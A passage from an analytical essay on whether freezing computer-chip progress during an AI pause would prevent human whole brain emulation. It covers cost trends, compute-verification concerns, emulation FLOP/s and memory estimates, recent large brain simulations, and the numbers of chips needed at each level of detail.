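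Production costs would also keep falling for a while. A factory that keeps making the same product usually makes it more cheaply over time, as workers waste less material and keep machines running longer. Economists call this an experience curve. Typically, the cost per unit falls by a fixed percentage each time the total number of units ever made doubles. *Slowing Moore's Law* mentions a 2013 study by Nagy and co-authors that found experience curves in more than sixty areas of manufacturing.

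The essay is roughly right that prices would soon level off if output stays constant. An experience curve has no floor in theory, but each doubling of total output would take twice as long as the one before. Suppose each doubling cuts costs by 20 per cent, and a fab has been making a chip at a steady rate for five years. The first cut takes another five years and the second takes ten more. After those fifteen years, a dollar buys about 1.6 times as much computing as at the start, whereas at today's rate of progress it would buy about 400 times as much. Costs would fall faster at first if the freeze began just after a process node entered production, because total output would double several times in the first few years.

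A freeze on process nodes alone would achieve much less. Asterisk's *How Hardware Affects AI Progress* reports that the cost of a transistor stopped falling in 2011, at the 28-nanometre node, and has risen since. AI chips still became better value, largely because engineers improved their designs. Del Sozzo and colleagues found that Nvidia raised 16-bit speed roughly tenfold by adding circuits for 16-bit arithmetic and then, from 2017, specialised units for multiplying grids of numbers. Google's third-generation TPU, made at 16 nanometres, was two to four times as fast as Nvidia's V100, made at the newer 12-nanometre node. Engineers can also stack layers of circuits to fit more transistors into the same area. A freeze would have to ban better designs as well as better manufacturing, as the MIRI draft does.

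Better software could still get more out of the frozen chips. Processors spend much of a training run waiting for data, and according to Asterisk they reach 30 to 75 per cent of their top speed. FlashAttention, a method that fetches data from memory less often, tripled the speed of training GPT-2, a small language model from 2019. Software cannot push a chip beyond its top speed, so a cluster running at half that speed could at most double its output this way. *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (2023) adds that better power supplies and cooling make the same chips cheaper to run.

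People sometimes cite the 2011 Thai floods as evidence of what happens when something interrupts progress in computer hardware. The floods closed factories that made a large share of the world's hard drives, and prices rose sharply. But according to *To Store or To Regenerate?*, a terabyte of hard-drive storage cost $46 in 2010 and $14.40 in 2022, an average fall of about 9 per cent a year. We can't tell from these two figures how much the floods slowed the decline. They may not have been the main cause of any slowdown, since the price of a terabyte of tape fell by only 8 per cent between the 2021 and 2025 generations, with no comparable disaster.

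The floods are a poor model of a technology freeze because they damaged factories but left engineers free to design better drives. A freeze would stop the design work and keep the factories open. The 2011 price rise is better evidence about a production halt, which would also make hardware scarce overnight.

The evidence suggests that computing would still get cheaper under a strict freeze, perhaps by a factor of two or three over the first decade. Without a freeze, the factor would be about 54 at current rates.

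### Whether inspectors could manage without a freeze

If a government can see what every large cluster is doing, it may not matter how cheap chips are. Inspectors can stop a forbidden run in a monitored data centre whether it costs a million dollars or a thousand. The MIRI draft also defines its cluster limit in H100-equivalents, so a chip that is twice as fast counts double. Scher and colleagues trust inspectors enough to let chip production continue, so why do they also want a technology freeze?

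The strongest reason is that cheaper computing would increase the number of people whom inspectors have to watch. Scher and colleagues chose the limit of 16 H100s partly because very few individuals own that much computing. If prices keep falling at the current rate, equivalent hardware would cost about $68,000 in five years and $9,300 in ten, so small businesses and keen hobbyists could exceed the limit by accident. Deliberate cheating would also become cheaper. A cluster that can perform 10²⁴ FLOP in two weeks costs about $27 million today, which only a state or a well-funded company is likely to risk on a secret project. In ten years, an equivalent cluster would cost $500,000.

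Supporters of verification could respond that manufacturers should build tamper-resistant monitoring controls into every AI chip. Inspectors would then not have to visit each owner, so a larger number of owners would matter less. A badly designed freeze could hinder this by keeping today's poorly secured chips in production. The MIRI draft avoids this problem because it restricts faster and more efficient designs but leaves companies free to make chips more secure. However, no existing controls could withstand a determined state, and if none ever can, a government without a freeze would have no good way to catch up with the spread of cheap computing.

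Cheaper computing becomes a bigger problem the longer a pause lasts. Over five years, chips would improve about sevenfold, and inspectors could probably cope. Over twenty years, they would improve nearly 3,000-fold. According to *Pause For Thought*, once people can train dangerous AI on ordinary machines, governments must restrict ordinary computing more and more severely or accept that someone will build it. A pause that waits for brain emulation could easily last twenty years, so the plans that most need emulation to succeed also have the strongest reason to freeze the chips it might run on.

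## How much computing an emulation needs, and what chip progress the estimates assume

Whether a human brain emulation could run on chips that have stopped improving depends on how much computing it needs. *Whole Brain Emulation: A Roadmap* (Sandberg and Bostrom, 2008) estimates that running one at normal speed would take between 10¹⁵ and 10⁴³ FLOP/s, depending on how finely the model represents the brain. The roadmap also gives the years in which each kind of emulation should become affordable, and nearly all of those dates assume that chips keep improving.

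### Building an estimate

Most estimates multiply four numbers:

FLOP/s = neurons × synapses per neuron × updates per second × operations per update

*Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition?* puts the number of synapses in a human brain at 170 trillion, or about 2,000 for each of its 86 billion neurons. In one of the simplest models, a neuron adds up the signals that reach it, the total leaks away over time, and the neuron fires if the total passes a threshold. A firing lasts about a thousandth of a second, so the computer might update every synapse 1,000 times for each simulated second. Sandberg and Bostrom allow ten operations per update, which gives:

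86 billion × 2,000 × 1,000 × 10 ≈ 1.7 × 10¹⁸ FLOP/s

The neurons themselves add almost nothing to the computing needed. In *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025*, the full version of their survey, Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues (2025) estimate that such a simple neuron takes 4 to 40 operations per millisecond. Even at 40, all 86 billion neurons need 3.4 × 10¹⁵ FLOP/s, about one five-hundredth of what the synapses need.

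The computer also has to store the state of every synapse. At about 100 bits each, 170 trillion synapses take up roughly 2.1 petabytes, or 2,100 one-terabyte laptop drives. Identifying one neuron among 86 billion takes 37 of those bits, which leaves 63 for the strength of the connection and its recent activity.

The result depends heavily on how programmers write the simulation. Many simulators update everything every tenth of a millisecond, which raises the total to 1.7 × 10¹⁹ FLOP/s. An event-driven simulator updates a synapse only when a signal arrives. If the average neuron fires ten times a second, the synapses then need only 1.7 × 10¹⁶ FLOP/s, a thousand times less. Zanichelli and colleagues expect smaller savings in densely connected networks that fire a lot, because tracking so many events also takes computation. More realistic neuron models are also hard to run this way, since their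 voltages change continuously.

The inventor Ray Kurzweil used the same method in 1999. He multiplied 100 billion neurons by 1,000 connections per neuron and 200 calculations a second per connection to get 2 × 10¹⁶ calculations a second. His figure is about a hundredth of the one above, mostly because he assumed fewer updates and counted each as a single calculation.

### The roadmap's levels of detail

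Sandberg and Bostrom adapted an eleven-level scheme that the neuroscientist John Fiala presented at the workshop. The table gives their figures for the eight levels where they estimated processing speed. Each level from 4 down adds detail to the one above it. Each year is the earliest in which a project could afford the hardware.

| Level | What the model tracks | FLOP/s | Memory (terabytes) | Memory affordable | Speed affordable, ordinary computers | Speed affordable, supercomputers |
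|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3. Analog network population model | Average activity of groups of neurons | 10¹⁵ | 50 | By 2008 | 2023 | 2008 |
| 4. Spiking neural network | Individual firings and the changing state of synapses | 10¹⁸ | 8,000 | 2019 | 2042 | 2019 |
| 5. Electrophysiology | Ion channels, currents and voltages in each part of a neuron | 10²² | 10,000 | 2019 | 2068 | 2033 |
| 6. Metabolome | Concentrations of metabolites and neurotransmitters | 10²⁵ | 10⁶ | 2029 | 2087 | 2044 |
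| 7. Proteome | Concentrations of proteins, and which genes are active | 10²⁶ | 10⁷ | 2034 | 2093 | 2048 |
| 8. States of protein complexes | How proteins fit together | 10²⁷ | 10⁸ | 2038 | 2100 | 2052 |
| 9. Distribution of complexes | Where in the cell those complexes are | 10³⁰ | 10⁹ | 2043 | 2119 | 2063 |
| 10. Stochastic behaviour of single molecules | The position of every molecule | 10⁴³ | 3.1 × 10¹⁴ | 2069 | 2201 | 2111 |

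Levels 1 and 2 treat the brain as a set of large modules, and level 11 covers quantum effects.

Going from level 4 to level 5 multiplies the required FLOP/s by 10,000. A level 5 model divides each neuron into about 10,000 compartments and calculates the voltage in each one, with 1,000 operations per update and 10,000 updates a second. Level 6 uses ten times as many compartments and tracks about a hundred chemicals in each, which multiplies the computation by another thousand. Level 10 is out of reach for any foreseeable computer. Zanichelli and colleagues report that simulations of individual atoms usually cover less than a millionth of a second, and they consider it unrealistic to simulate even one neuron this way for a useful length of time.

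These figures are rough, and some of the arithmetic is wrong. For example, the inputs for the spiking level multiply to 10¹⁹ FLOP/s, ten times the printed number. Sandberg and Bostrom called their estimates "quite debatable" but thought exact numbers unnecessary, because needing ten times as much computing would delay emulation by only about five years. That reasoning holds only while chips keep improving, since under a technology freeze a project that needed ten times as much computing would have to buy ten times as much hardware.

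### How the dates follow from Moore's law

Sandberg and Bostrom took past trends in computer prices and assumed that they would continue unchanged. Memory per dollar had been growing tenfold every 4.8 years. Speed per dollar had been growing tenfold every 6.4 years for ordinary computers, and they used 3.7 years for supercomputers. Each date then follows from one formula:

year = starting year + years per tenfold gain × log₁₀(FLOP/s needed ÷ FLOP/s affordable at the start)

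In 2008, the fastest supercomputer, Roadrunner, cost about $100 million and performed roughly 10¹⁵ FLOP/s. Emulation at the electrophysiology level needs 10²² FLOP/s, or seven more tenfold gains. At 3.7 years per gain, that takes about 26 years, which is where the date of 2033 comes from. The roadmap labels both sets of processing dates as the earliest for $1 million, but the supercomputer dates fit only a $100 million machine. At $1 million, each supercomputer date would fall about seven years later.

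The supercomputer trend has also turned out to be too optimistic. Sandberg and Bostrom took their rate, a tenfold gain every 3.7 years (86 per cent a year), from the speed of the world's top machines, whose prices are mostly unpublished. Those machines were getting faster partly because they contained more processors, which made them cost more. El Capitan, which reached 1.74 × 10¹⁸ FLOP/s in 2024, provides a rough check. If it cost about $600 million, which Zanichelli and colleagues give as typical for such machines, speed per dollar had risen about 280-fold since Roadrunner, while the roadmap's rate implied about 21,000-fold.

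Actual growth, at about 42 per cent a year, almost exactly matches the roadmap's assumption for ordinary computers. If it continued from El Capitan's level, $100 million would buy a machine for an electrophysiology-level emulation in about 2054 instead of 2033. Low-precision AI chips would bring that forward by six or seven years, since they offer roughly ten times as much speed per dollar.

If chips stopped improving, the formula would give no date for any hardware not yet available, because the next tenfold gain would never come. On the roadmap's schedule, by 2026 there would already be enough hardware for the population model, enough memory for spiking and electrophysiological models, and, on the optimistic estimate, enough processing power to run a spiking model. A freeze that year would come before there was enough processing power for level 5 or any later level. Prices would probably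 fall somewhat further even under a strict freeze, but a threefold gain is less than half of a tenfold step on a logarithmic scale, and electrophysiology is four such steps beyond spiking neurons.

A project could instead spend more money or run the emulation slowly. For ordinary computers, the roadmap treats raising the budget from $1 million to $1 billion as equivalent to 19 years of progress. An emulation run at one-hundredth of normal speed needs one-hundredth of the FLOP/s but the same amount of memory.

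Sandberg later dropped the assumption that Moore's law would continue unchanged. In *Monte Carlo model of brain emulation development* (Sandberg, 2014), he generated 100,000 possible futures. Each had a randomly chosen level of detail (centred on electrophysiology), a budget between $1 million and $1 billion, and its own dates for success in scanning and neuroscience. Each also had its own curve of computing prices, which he fitted to historical data and allowed to flatten. Emulation arrived once scanning and neuroscience had succeeded and the budget could buy enough computing for the chosen level of detail.

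In the futures where emulation arrived, the median arrival date was 2064. Hardware was the last requirement to be met in 56 per cent of cases, neuroscience in 35 per cent and scanning in 8 per cent. Hardware never became good enough in 20 per cent of all the futures, but that share rose to 51 per cent when Sandberg used a different set of historical prices. His projections of computing per dollar in 2100 spanned 37 orders of magnitude, and he described the inputs as largely his own guesses.

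The model is still useful for thinking about a freeze. A freeze in the 2020s could block many of the 35 per cent of cases where neuroscience came last, because the hardware in those cases only had to be ready before the neuroscience, which might not have been ready until 2050. A freeze would also stop improvements in energy efficiency. Most of Sandberg's emulations used far more power than a living brain, and some used more than the world's entire electricity production.

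### Matching a brain's abilities

Some well-known estimates of the brain's computing power are much lower because they cover the computing needed to do the brain's tasks as well as the brain does, rather than to emulate it. Carlsmith (2020) made such an estimate in *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?*. In his summary, *New report on how much computational power it takes to match the human brain*, he thought it more likely than not that 10¹⁵ FLOP/s would be enough, which is about the speed of a single H100.

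Carlsmith consulted more than 30 experts and used four methods. One relies on Landauer's principle, a physical law that sets a minimum energy for erasing a bit of information. The brain's energy supply therefore limits how many bits it can erase each second, and a further argument turns this into a limit on FLOP/s. Another starts from how much information the parts of the brain send to each other.

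A program that only has to match a person's abilities can take shortcuts that an emulation cannot. A pocket calculator multiplies faster than any accountant and needs very little computing power, but an emulation of the accountant would have to simulate billions of neurons to do the same multiplication.

Carlsmith's figure therefore doesn't show that one H100 could run an emulation. It is a thousandth of the roadmap's figure for spiking neurons and a ten-millionth of its figure for electrophysiology. It is more relevant to the hardware that de novo AGI might need, though Carlsmith cautions that someone would still have to find the right software and that memory and bandwidth could also be limits.

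Other estimates of the brain's capacity also fall below most emulation figures. AI Impacts' *Brain performance in FLOPS* reports Eric Drexler's estimate of less than 10¹⁵ FLOP/s, which he reached by comparing narrow AI systems with similar tasks in the brain. AI Impacts' own estimate, based on the amount of communication in the brain, is roughly 10¹⁶ to 3 × 10¹⁷ FLOP/s. It assumes that brains and computers have the same ratio of arithmetic to communication, which AI Impacts has not investigated.

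### Why memory is the tighter limit

In 2008, Sandberg and Bostrom thought storing a brain model would be easier than running it fast enough. Zanichelli and colleagues now think the reverse, because processors have improved much faster than the memory that supplies their data. The speed of the best processors has grown about threefold every two years, while memory bandwidth has grown 1.6-fold and the speed of links between chips 1.4-fold. El Capitan is about 42,000 times as fast as NEC's Earth Simulator was in 2004, but has only about 540 times as much memory as the Earth Simulator's 10 terabytes.

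This imbalance is a serious problem for brain models because they do very little arithmetic on each piece of data. In the worked estimate above, the computer performs ten operations on each synapse's 12.5 bytes, which is less than one operation per byte. An AI chip can perform hundreds of operations in the time it takes to fetch one byte, so it would be idle most of the time. To update every synapse 1,000 times a second, the computer would have to read all 2.1 petabytes 1,000 times a second.

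In their hardware chapter, Zanichelli and colleagues consider two models. The simpler one uses the threshold neurons described above. The other divides each neuron into five compartments with realistic ion channels, and its synapses briefly weaken or strengthen with use. Zanichelli and colleagues summarise the requirements as follows.

| Brain | FLOP/s | Memory |
|---|---|---|
| Mouse | 5–10 × 10¹⁵ | 1–2 terabytes |
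| Human | About 10¹⁹ | 1–3 petabytes |

The human figure is a thousandth of the roadmap's for electrophysiology, even though one of the two models includes ion channels. Most of the difference comes from the number of compartments per neuron. At 1,200 operations per compartment per millisecond, which the roadmap also cites, the whole brain needs about 5 × 10¹⁷ FLOP/s with five compartments per neuron and about 10²¹ with 10,000. Zanichelli and colleagues note that two to five compartments may be enough in many situations, but that highly detailed models might need hundreds.

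Both models leave out the supporting cells called glia, the slower chemical signals that alter how whole groups of neurons behave, and the lasting changes in synapses that store new memories. So 10¹⁹ FLOP/s is probably too low for the emulated researchers that supporters of a pause have in mind.

The chapter also repeats the roadmap's upper estimate for storage, 1.12 × 10²⁸ bits, which appears to be an error. The inputs are 10¹⁵ compartments at 14 bytes each, which is 1.12 × 10¹⁷ bits, or 14 petabytes. A detailed electrical model therefore needs only several times as much memory as a simple one, although it may need thousands of times as many FLOP/s.

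Michael Andregg, who founded a company that builds optical computers, argued in a 2023 talk that estimates often overlook communication. He divided the requirement into memory, processors and the links between them, and put the price of networking equipment at $10 per gigabit per second. If every neuron fired ten times a second, and each time sent a 37-bit address across the network to each of its 2,000 synapses, the network would have to carry about 64 million gigabits a second. Equipment for that would cost around $640 million at Andregg's price. This is a pessimistic case, because signals between neurons on the same chip would not use the network. Andregg thought emulation might be easier than people assume, particularly if a model of the brain's circuits is enough, and he expected the computing to become less of an obstacle within five to ten years.

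If memory is the main limit, a freeze might set emulation back less than the growth in FLOP/s suggests, because memory on AI chips has improved much more slowly than arithmetic. Del Sozzo and colleagues found that memory per dollar grew by 9 per cent a year on Nvidia's chips. At that rate, it would grow only about 2.4-fold in ten years, compared with 54-fold for FLOP/s per dollar. The roadmap assumed much faster growth in memory per dollar, 62 per cent a year, but the two rates are not strictly comparable because the roadmap's figure is for ordinary computer memory.

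These figures cover only running a finished emulation. Before that, researchers have to adjust the model until it behaves like the recorded brain, which may mean running it many times. Zanichelli and colleagues give no estimate for this stage because the computing needed varies so much with the model, the data and the method.

### What would settle the level of detail

In an informal poll at the 2007 workshop, participants tended to favour levels 4 to 6, which would need 10¹⁸ to 10²⁵ FLOP/s. Two participants were more hopeful about coarser models. Another two thought the first emulations might need some elements from levels 8 and 9, after which researchers could learn to emulate brains mostly at levels 4 and 5. Fiala thought level 4 was the minimum needed to capture the differences between individual people's brains. He expected that level 6 or finer would probably be needed to capture everything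 ion channels and changing proteins contribute to the brain's computing.

They were disagreeing about what Sandberg and Bostrom call scale separation. A program that emulates an old games console can ignore the exact voltage in each wire, because the game depends only on whether the console reads it as a 0 or a 1. The brain may also have a level below which details can be ignored. For example, if the chemistry of a synapse matters only through its effect on the strength of the connection, a simple rule could replace it. Other systems have no such level. In turbulent air, small eddies keep altering large ones, so a forecaster who leaves out the small ones gets the large ones wrong. Sandberg and Bostrom accept that whole brain emulation would be infeasible if the brain were like that at every scale.

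The amount of computing needed also depends on what counts as a successful emulation. The roadmap distinguishes an emulation that behaves like a typical human from one that keeps most of a particular person's memories and skills. A stricter standard requires the emulation to do a normally human job. A plan to have emulated people solve the alignment problem requires emulations that meet at least this job standard. If the plan also relies on their good values, it requires faithful copies of the individuals too.

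Experiments could settle much of this. Sandberg and Bostrom suggest building a "gold standard" model at the finest possible resolution, then removing detail until its behaviour noticeably changes. Zanichelli and colleagues recommend starting with the roundworm, the larval zebrafish and the fruit fly. Researchers would record brain activity, map the wiring and identify the molecules at the synapses in the same animal. They could then see which kinds of data a model needs to predict the activity, and check its predictions by switching particular neurons on or off.

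Some tests of this kind already exist. In ZAPBench, a model receives ten seconds of recorded activity from more than 70,000 zebrafish neurons and must predict the next thirty seconds. No model will match the recording perfectly, since a living brain does not respond exactly the same way twice. Sandberg and Bostrom therefore suggest accepting errors smaller than the brain's natural variation.

Existing computers could run many of these experiments, so a chip freeze would do little to prevent them. A fruit fly has about 50 million synapses, a twenty-millionth of the number the roadmap assumes for a human. If the computing required scales with the number of synapses, a fly model at level 6 needs about 5 × 10¹⁷ FLOP/s, less than a third of El Capitan's speed. Scientists could run it more slowly on a smaller machine.

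In their short summary of the project, Zanichelli and colleagues call experimental data the main barrier to better emulations, ahead of hardware and algorithms. The capacity to collect it has grown only about fivefold per decade since the 1980s. They think a project to emulate a brain of fewer than a million neurons would cost in the low hundreds of millions of dollars and could succeed within a decade. Muir (2026), in *How far are we from human brain simulation*, likewise suggests that scientists could re-create a small animal's brain function in the next several years. Muir's article comes from the Allen Institute, where Anton Arkhipov, one of the survey's co-authors, works.

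Mammal brains are much harder to map. Asimov Press' *Building Brains on a Computer* cites a Wellcome Trust report that estimated imaging a mouse brain would cost $200–300 million and having people correct the wiring map would cost another $7–21 billion. The whole project would take up to 17 years. Better software has since made the corrections cheaper.

A successful fly emulation would show how much detail is needed to emulate a fly, but emulating a human may require more. Flies live for weeks, while a person's memories last for decades and may depend on slow chemical changes that matter little in a fly. If researchers discovered that they needed more detail only when they reached larger brains, they might need a thousand times more computing than planned, after a freeze had stopped computing from getting cheaper.

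## What large brain simulations have achieved on existing machines

Two Chinese research groups have simulated networks of 86 billion neurons, as many as a human brain has, on computers that would still exist under a technology freeze. Both groups used very simple neurons and chose individual connections at random, because nobody has mapped the wiring of a human brain, so neither network is an emulation. Other researchers have used real wiring maps or more realistic neurons, but only for much smaller brains.

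The table compares the main simulations of mammalian brain tissue. "Simple" neurons are threshold models without compartments. GPUs are chips such as the H100.

| Network | Machine | Neurons | Synapses | Neuron model | Speed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patch of cortex (2026) | 4 Graphcore chips | 77,000 | 300 million | Simple | 22.7 times faster than real time |
| Macaque visual cortex (2025) | 32 GPUs | 4.1 million | 24 billion | Simple | About 15 times slower |
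| Mouse cortex (2025) | Fugaku supercomputer | 9 million | 26 billion | Hundreds of compartments | Up to 32 times slower |
| Human-scale, Fudan University (2022) | 14,012 GPUs | 86 billion | 47.8 trillion | Simple | 65 to 119 times slower |
| Human-scale, Shenzhen (2026) | LineShine supercomputer | 86 billion | 100 trillion | Simple | Not reported |

### A fruit fly with real wiring

The adult fruit fly has the largest brain that scientists have mapped completely, so a fly model can use the real connections between neurons. Zanichelli and colleagues report that a single GPU can simulate an insect-sized nervous system, and that whole-brain fly models reproduce the known behaviour of some circuits.

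Computing power is therefore not the main obstacle to turning these models into emulations. Most wiring maps lack details such as which chemicals a neuron releases and which receptors its targets have, so modellers must estimate how strongly each connection acts. Recordings of brain activity are often not enough to determine these strengths, because different sets of strengths can produce the same activity. Muir of the Allen Institute calls the current fly models basic and reports that scientists think a full fly emulation could take three to eight years.

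### A mouse cortex with detailed neurons

In 2025, Anton Arkhipov in the United States and Tadashi Yamazaki in Japan led a simulation of a mouse's whole cortex, the outer layer of its brain. According to the University of Electro-Communications' *One of World's Most Detailed Virtual Brain Simulations* (2025), the model covers 86 connected regions and ran on Fugaku, a Japanese supercomputer that performs more than 400 quadrillion operations a second. The model represents each neuron as a branching tree of hundreds of compartments. Arkhipov told GeekWire that simulating one second of brain activity took at most 32 seconds.

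The cell properties and connections came from Allen Institute databases, which pool measurements from many mice, so the model doesn't copy any one animal. A video in the Allen Institute's *One of world's most detailed virtual brain simulations* shows the cortex in a resting state, but resting activity doesn't establish whether the model could guide a mouse through a maze. According to *Fugaku Supercomputer Powers Detailed Mouse Brain Simulation*, the model lacks plasticity (lasting changes in synapses), the slower chemical signals between neurons and detailed sensory input.

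The simulation gives a rough measure of how much computation detailed neurons need. *CerebroSim* (Feng, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) cites an estimated speed of 7.3 × 10¹⁵ FLOP/s for the mouse model. If Fugaku sustained that speed for the 32 seconds it took to simulate one second, each neuron needed about 26 billion operations per simulated second. At that rate, simulating 86 billion neurons in real time would take about 2 × 10²¹ FLOP/s, some 200 times Zanichelli and colleagues' figure for a human brain. That total is probably too high, because most human neurons are small cells in the cerebellum that should need fewer compartments. The 16 billion or so neurons in the cortex would need about 4 × 10²⁰ FLOP/s.

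### Networks the size of a human brain

The number of neurons in the largest simulations has grown quickly. Modha (2007) reported that an IBM team had simulated 8 million simple neurons, with 6,300 synapses each, ten times slower than real time on 4,096 processors. By 2022, a Japanese group had simulated 45 billion neurons and 35 trillion synapses on the Fugaku supercomputer, according to RIKEN, the institute that houses it. Their network produced beta and gamma waves like those of a resting brain.

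*Simulation and assimilation of the digital human brain* (Lu, Du and colleagues, 2022) describes a simulation of 86 billion neurons by a team at Fudan University in Shanghai. The team used magnetic resonance imaging (MRI) scans of a co-author's brain, divided it into about 24,000 small blocks, and gave each block neurons in proportion to its grey matter. From scans of the brain's nerve fibres, they estimated how likely the neurons in one block were to connect to those in another, then chose the individual connections at random according to those probabilities.

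To set the synapse strengths, Lu and colleagues first adjusted a smaller network of 200 million neurons until its simulated blood-oxygen signal matched that of the scanned author. MRI scanners use this signal as an indirect measure of brain activity. They then drew the strengths for the full network from the same distributions. One second of brain activity took 65 seconds to compute when neurons fired about seven times a second, and 119 seconds when they fired about 30 times. Even at the lower firing rate, simulating a ten-minute conversation would take almost 11 hours.

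Feng and colleagues used a similar method on LineShine, a supercomputer in Shenzhen, and roughly doubled the number of synapses. The main computation took about 49 minutes, but they do not report how long a period of brain activity it simulated, so its speed relative to a real brain is unknown.

No European machine appears to have completed a run on this scale. The largest run in *Scalable Construction of Spiking Neural Networks using up to thousands of GPUs* (Golosio, Tiddia and colleagues, 2025) had 230 million neurons and 2.59 trillion synapses, and used 1,024 GPUs of the Italian supercomputer Leonardo. To estimate what larger networks would need, the researchers had four GPUs build their share of one as if thousands of others were doing the same. This measures memory use and set-up time without simulating any neurons firing. Tangermann's *Scientists Preparing to Simulate Human Brain on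 Supercomputer* reported that a team at Germany's Jülich Research Centre had shown that a network the size of the human cortex, with 20 billion neurons and 100 trillion synapses, could run on JUPITER, an exascale supercomputer (one that can perform at least 10¹⁸ FLOP/s). The 2025 paper, whose co-authors include the leader of the Jülich team, gives those numbers only as a projection.

Golosio and colleagues also ran the macaque model in the table. They checked its firing patterns against an earlier version of their own software, which shows that the new program works but not that the model matches a macaque's brain.

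### How memory and communication limit the simulations

In simulations of simple neurons, processors spend most of their time waiting for data, because a neuron's targets may be scattered across memory. LineShine therefore averaged 2.4 × 10¹⁶ FLOP/s, about 1 per cent of the top speed of the processors it was using. Detailed neurons need more arithmetic, but the mouse simulation still used less than 2 per cent of Fugaku's top speed, so arithmetic speed probably didn't limit it either.

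Memory limits the size of a network. In the Fudan simulation, the 16 gigabytes of memory on each GPU determined how many neurons it could hold. Golosio and colleagues found that connections take up most of the memory in very large networks. The size of the whole network also matters because each machine may have to keep tables that cover all of it. *A Unified Intermediate Representation and Execution Architecture* (2026) describes tests of random networks with up to 860 million neurons. Each processor needed more memory as the network grew, even though it held about the same number of neurons. Adding machines may therefore not be enough to reach 86 billion neurons with that software.

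Communication between machines also limits these simulations. On LineShine, the average message was only 357 bytes, while network links typically need messages of several thousand bytes to approach full speed. Feng and colleagues bundled messages going the same way. They also used the delays in the model to overlap communication with computation, so a signal that takes several steps to reach its target can cross the network while the processors do other work. Together, these changes made the program 59 to 262 per cent faster.

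Simulations can run much faster if each processor has its data close by. *Fast and Flexible Spiking Network Simulations on Massively Distributed On-Chip Memory Accelerators* (Schöfmann, Finkbeiner and colleagues, 2026) describes a simulation of one square millimetre of cortex on four chips from the British company Graphcore, which give every core its own small, fast memory. The simulation ran 22.7 times faster than real time on four chips but only up to 15.6 times faster on eight, presumably because more signals had to pass between chips. Because the memories are small, each chip held only about 75 million synapses, so the 170 trillion in a human brain would need about 2.3 million chips.

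### Why a human-scale network is not a human emulation

A person's memories and skills depend largely on which neurons connect and how strongly. The Fudan and LineShine networks lack this information because MRI cannot show individual synapses. Fibre scans don't even show which way signals travel. The Fudan network also has only about 560 synapses per neuron, compared with about 2,000 in a real brain. Lu and colleagues acknowledge that it leaves out signal delays, many kinds of receptor and ion channel, and the synaptic changes that underlie learning.

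Random wiring also makes the computing easier. Feng and colleagues developed a way to avoid storing synapses. Whenever a neuron fires, the program recreates its connections from a formula that gives the same random-looking result each time. In a test on a small part of the brain, this and a more compact index cut memory use to 22 per cent of the original. The method works because the connections are random and never change. A real person's synapses follow no such formula, so an emulation would have to store them.

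The strongest evidence that the Fudan network resembles its subject is a correlation of 0.93 between its simulated blood-oxygen signals and his at rest, but Lu and colleagues had tuned the network to match those same signals. Each block of cortex also contains about 830,000 neurons on average, so the signal reveals very little about any one neuron's activity, and very different networks could produce the same averages. Lu and colleagues acknowledge that a good fit at this resolution is limited evidence of the model's scientific value.

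They also tested the network on a task in which the scanned author rated how pleasant pictures were. Lu and colleagues worked out an input signal from the recorded activity of the man's visual cortex and fed it into the matching part of the network, which did not process the pictures themselves. The simulated and real signals correlated at 0.98 in that part, as one would expect after fitting, but at 0.53 on average across the brain. A separate statistical model then predicted his ratings from the network's activity, and its predictions correlated with the real ratings at 0.575. This suggests that activity spreads through the network somewhat as it does through his brain, but it doesn't show that the network could process a picture and rate it.

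Feng and colleagues did less to test their network against a real brain. They compared the firing patterns of 5,638 neurons from a region that processes touch in a normal version of the network and a version meant to represent epilepsy. They left out plasticity because biologists don't yet know enough to set its rules across a whole brain.

Thomas Nowotny, a professor at the University of Sussex, told New Scientist that even if researchers can make simulations the size of a brain, "we can't make simulations of the brain". Markus Diesmann, who leads the Jülich team, is more optimistic about what researchers can learn from size alone, because large networks can do things that small ones cannot. Both could be right, since simulating a random network might help explain how brain waves arise even if the network contains no one's memories.

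### Large networks on frozen chips

People could still repeat these simulations under a technology freeze, and existing machines may have enough memory for a more faithful one. The part of LineShine that Feng and colleagues used has about 10.6 petabytes, while Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that a human model needs 1 to 3. If someone had a complete map of a person's synapses, LineShine could probably store the connections in a simple model of that brain instead of recreating them with a formula. None of these simulations shows whether simple neurons would be enough to reproduce the person, and nobody has run a human-scale network with neurons as detailed as those in the mouse model.

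Speed would be harder to improve under a freeze. Researchers have long compared machines by simulating the patch of cortex in the table, and in 2019 the fastest simulation of it ran in real time. Schöfmann and colleagues report that most progress on conventional processors has followed hardware improvements, with simulations becoming roughly four times as fast each time the process node's nominal length halves. Better software can help, but it doesn't speed up every stage equally. Golosio and colleagues cut the setup time for the macaque network from 686 seconds to 56 on the same 32 GPUs, while the simulation itself ran only slightly faster than before.

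Slow simulations particularly hinder research on learning. Schöfmann and colleagues point out that lasting changes in synapses can take hours or days of brain time. At the Fudan network's best speed, simulating one day of brain time would take more than two months, not counting the extra computation that learning requires. Researchers trying to find the right learning rules would have to repeat such runs many times, or study learning in much smaller networks.

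## Whether a human emulation could run on frozen hardware

A government could probably run a simple spiking model of a human brain on today's chips, at normal speed, for a few billion dollars. The roadmap's electrophysiology level would take at least $316 billion of hardware, and a model of the brain's chemistry would need hundreds of times more AI chips than exist. A freeze therefore matters most for models of intermediate detail, which better chips would have made feasible in a decade or two.

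### From levels of detail to numbers of chips

An H100 performs 990 trillion FLOP/s and has 80 gigabytes of memory. Dividing a model's speed and memory requirements by these figures gives two chip counts, and the machine needs the larger one. The table uses that count to calculate cost, power and share of the world's stock. It assumes that each chip costs $31,250 and draws 700 watts, and that the world has 20 million H100-equivalents.

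| Level of detail | Chips for speed | Chips for memory | Cost | Power | Share of world stock |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3. Population model | 1 | 625 | $20 million | 0.4 MW | 0.003% |
| 4. Spiking neural network | 1,000 | 100,000 | $3.1 billion | 70 MW | 0.5% |
| Zanichelli and colleagues' human model | 10,000 | 12,500–37,500 | $0.4–1.2 billion | 9–26 MW | 0.06–0.2% |
| 5. Electrophysiology | 10 million | 125,000 | $316 billion | 7 GW | 50% |
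| 6. Metabolome | 10 billion | 12.5 million | $316 trillion | 7 TW | 500 times the stock |
| 7. Proteome | 100 billion | 125 million | $3 × 10¹⁵ | 70 TW | 5,000 times |
| 8. States of protein complexes | 1 trillion | 1.25 billion | $3 × 10¹⁶ | 700 TW | 50,000 times |
| 9. Distribution of complexes | 10¹⁵ | 12.5 billion | $3 × 10¹⁹ | 700,000 TW | 50 million times |
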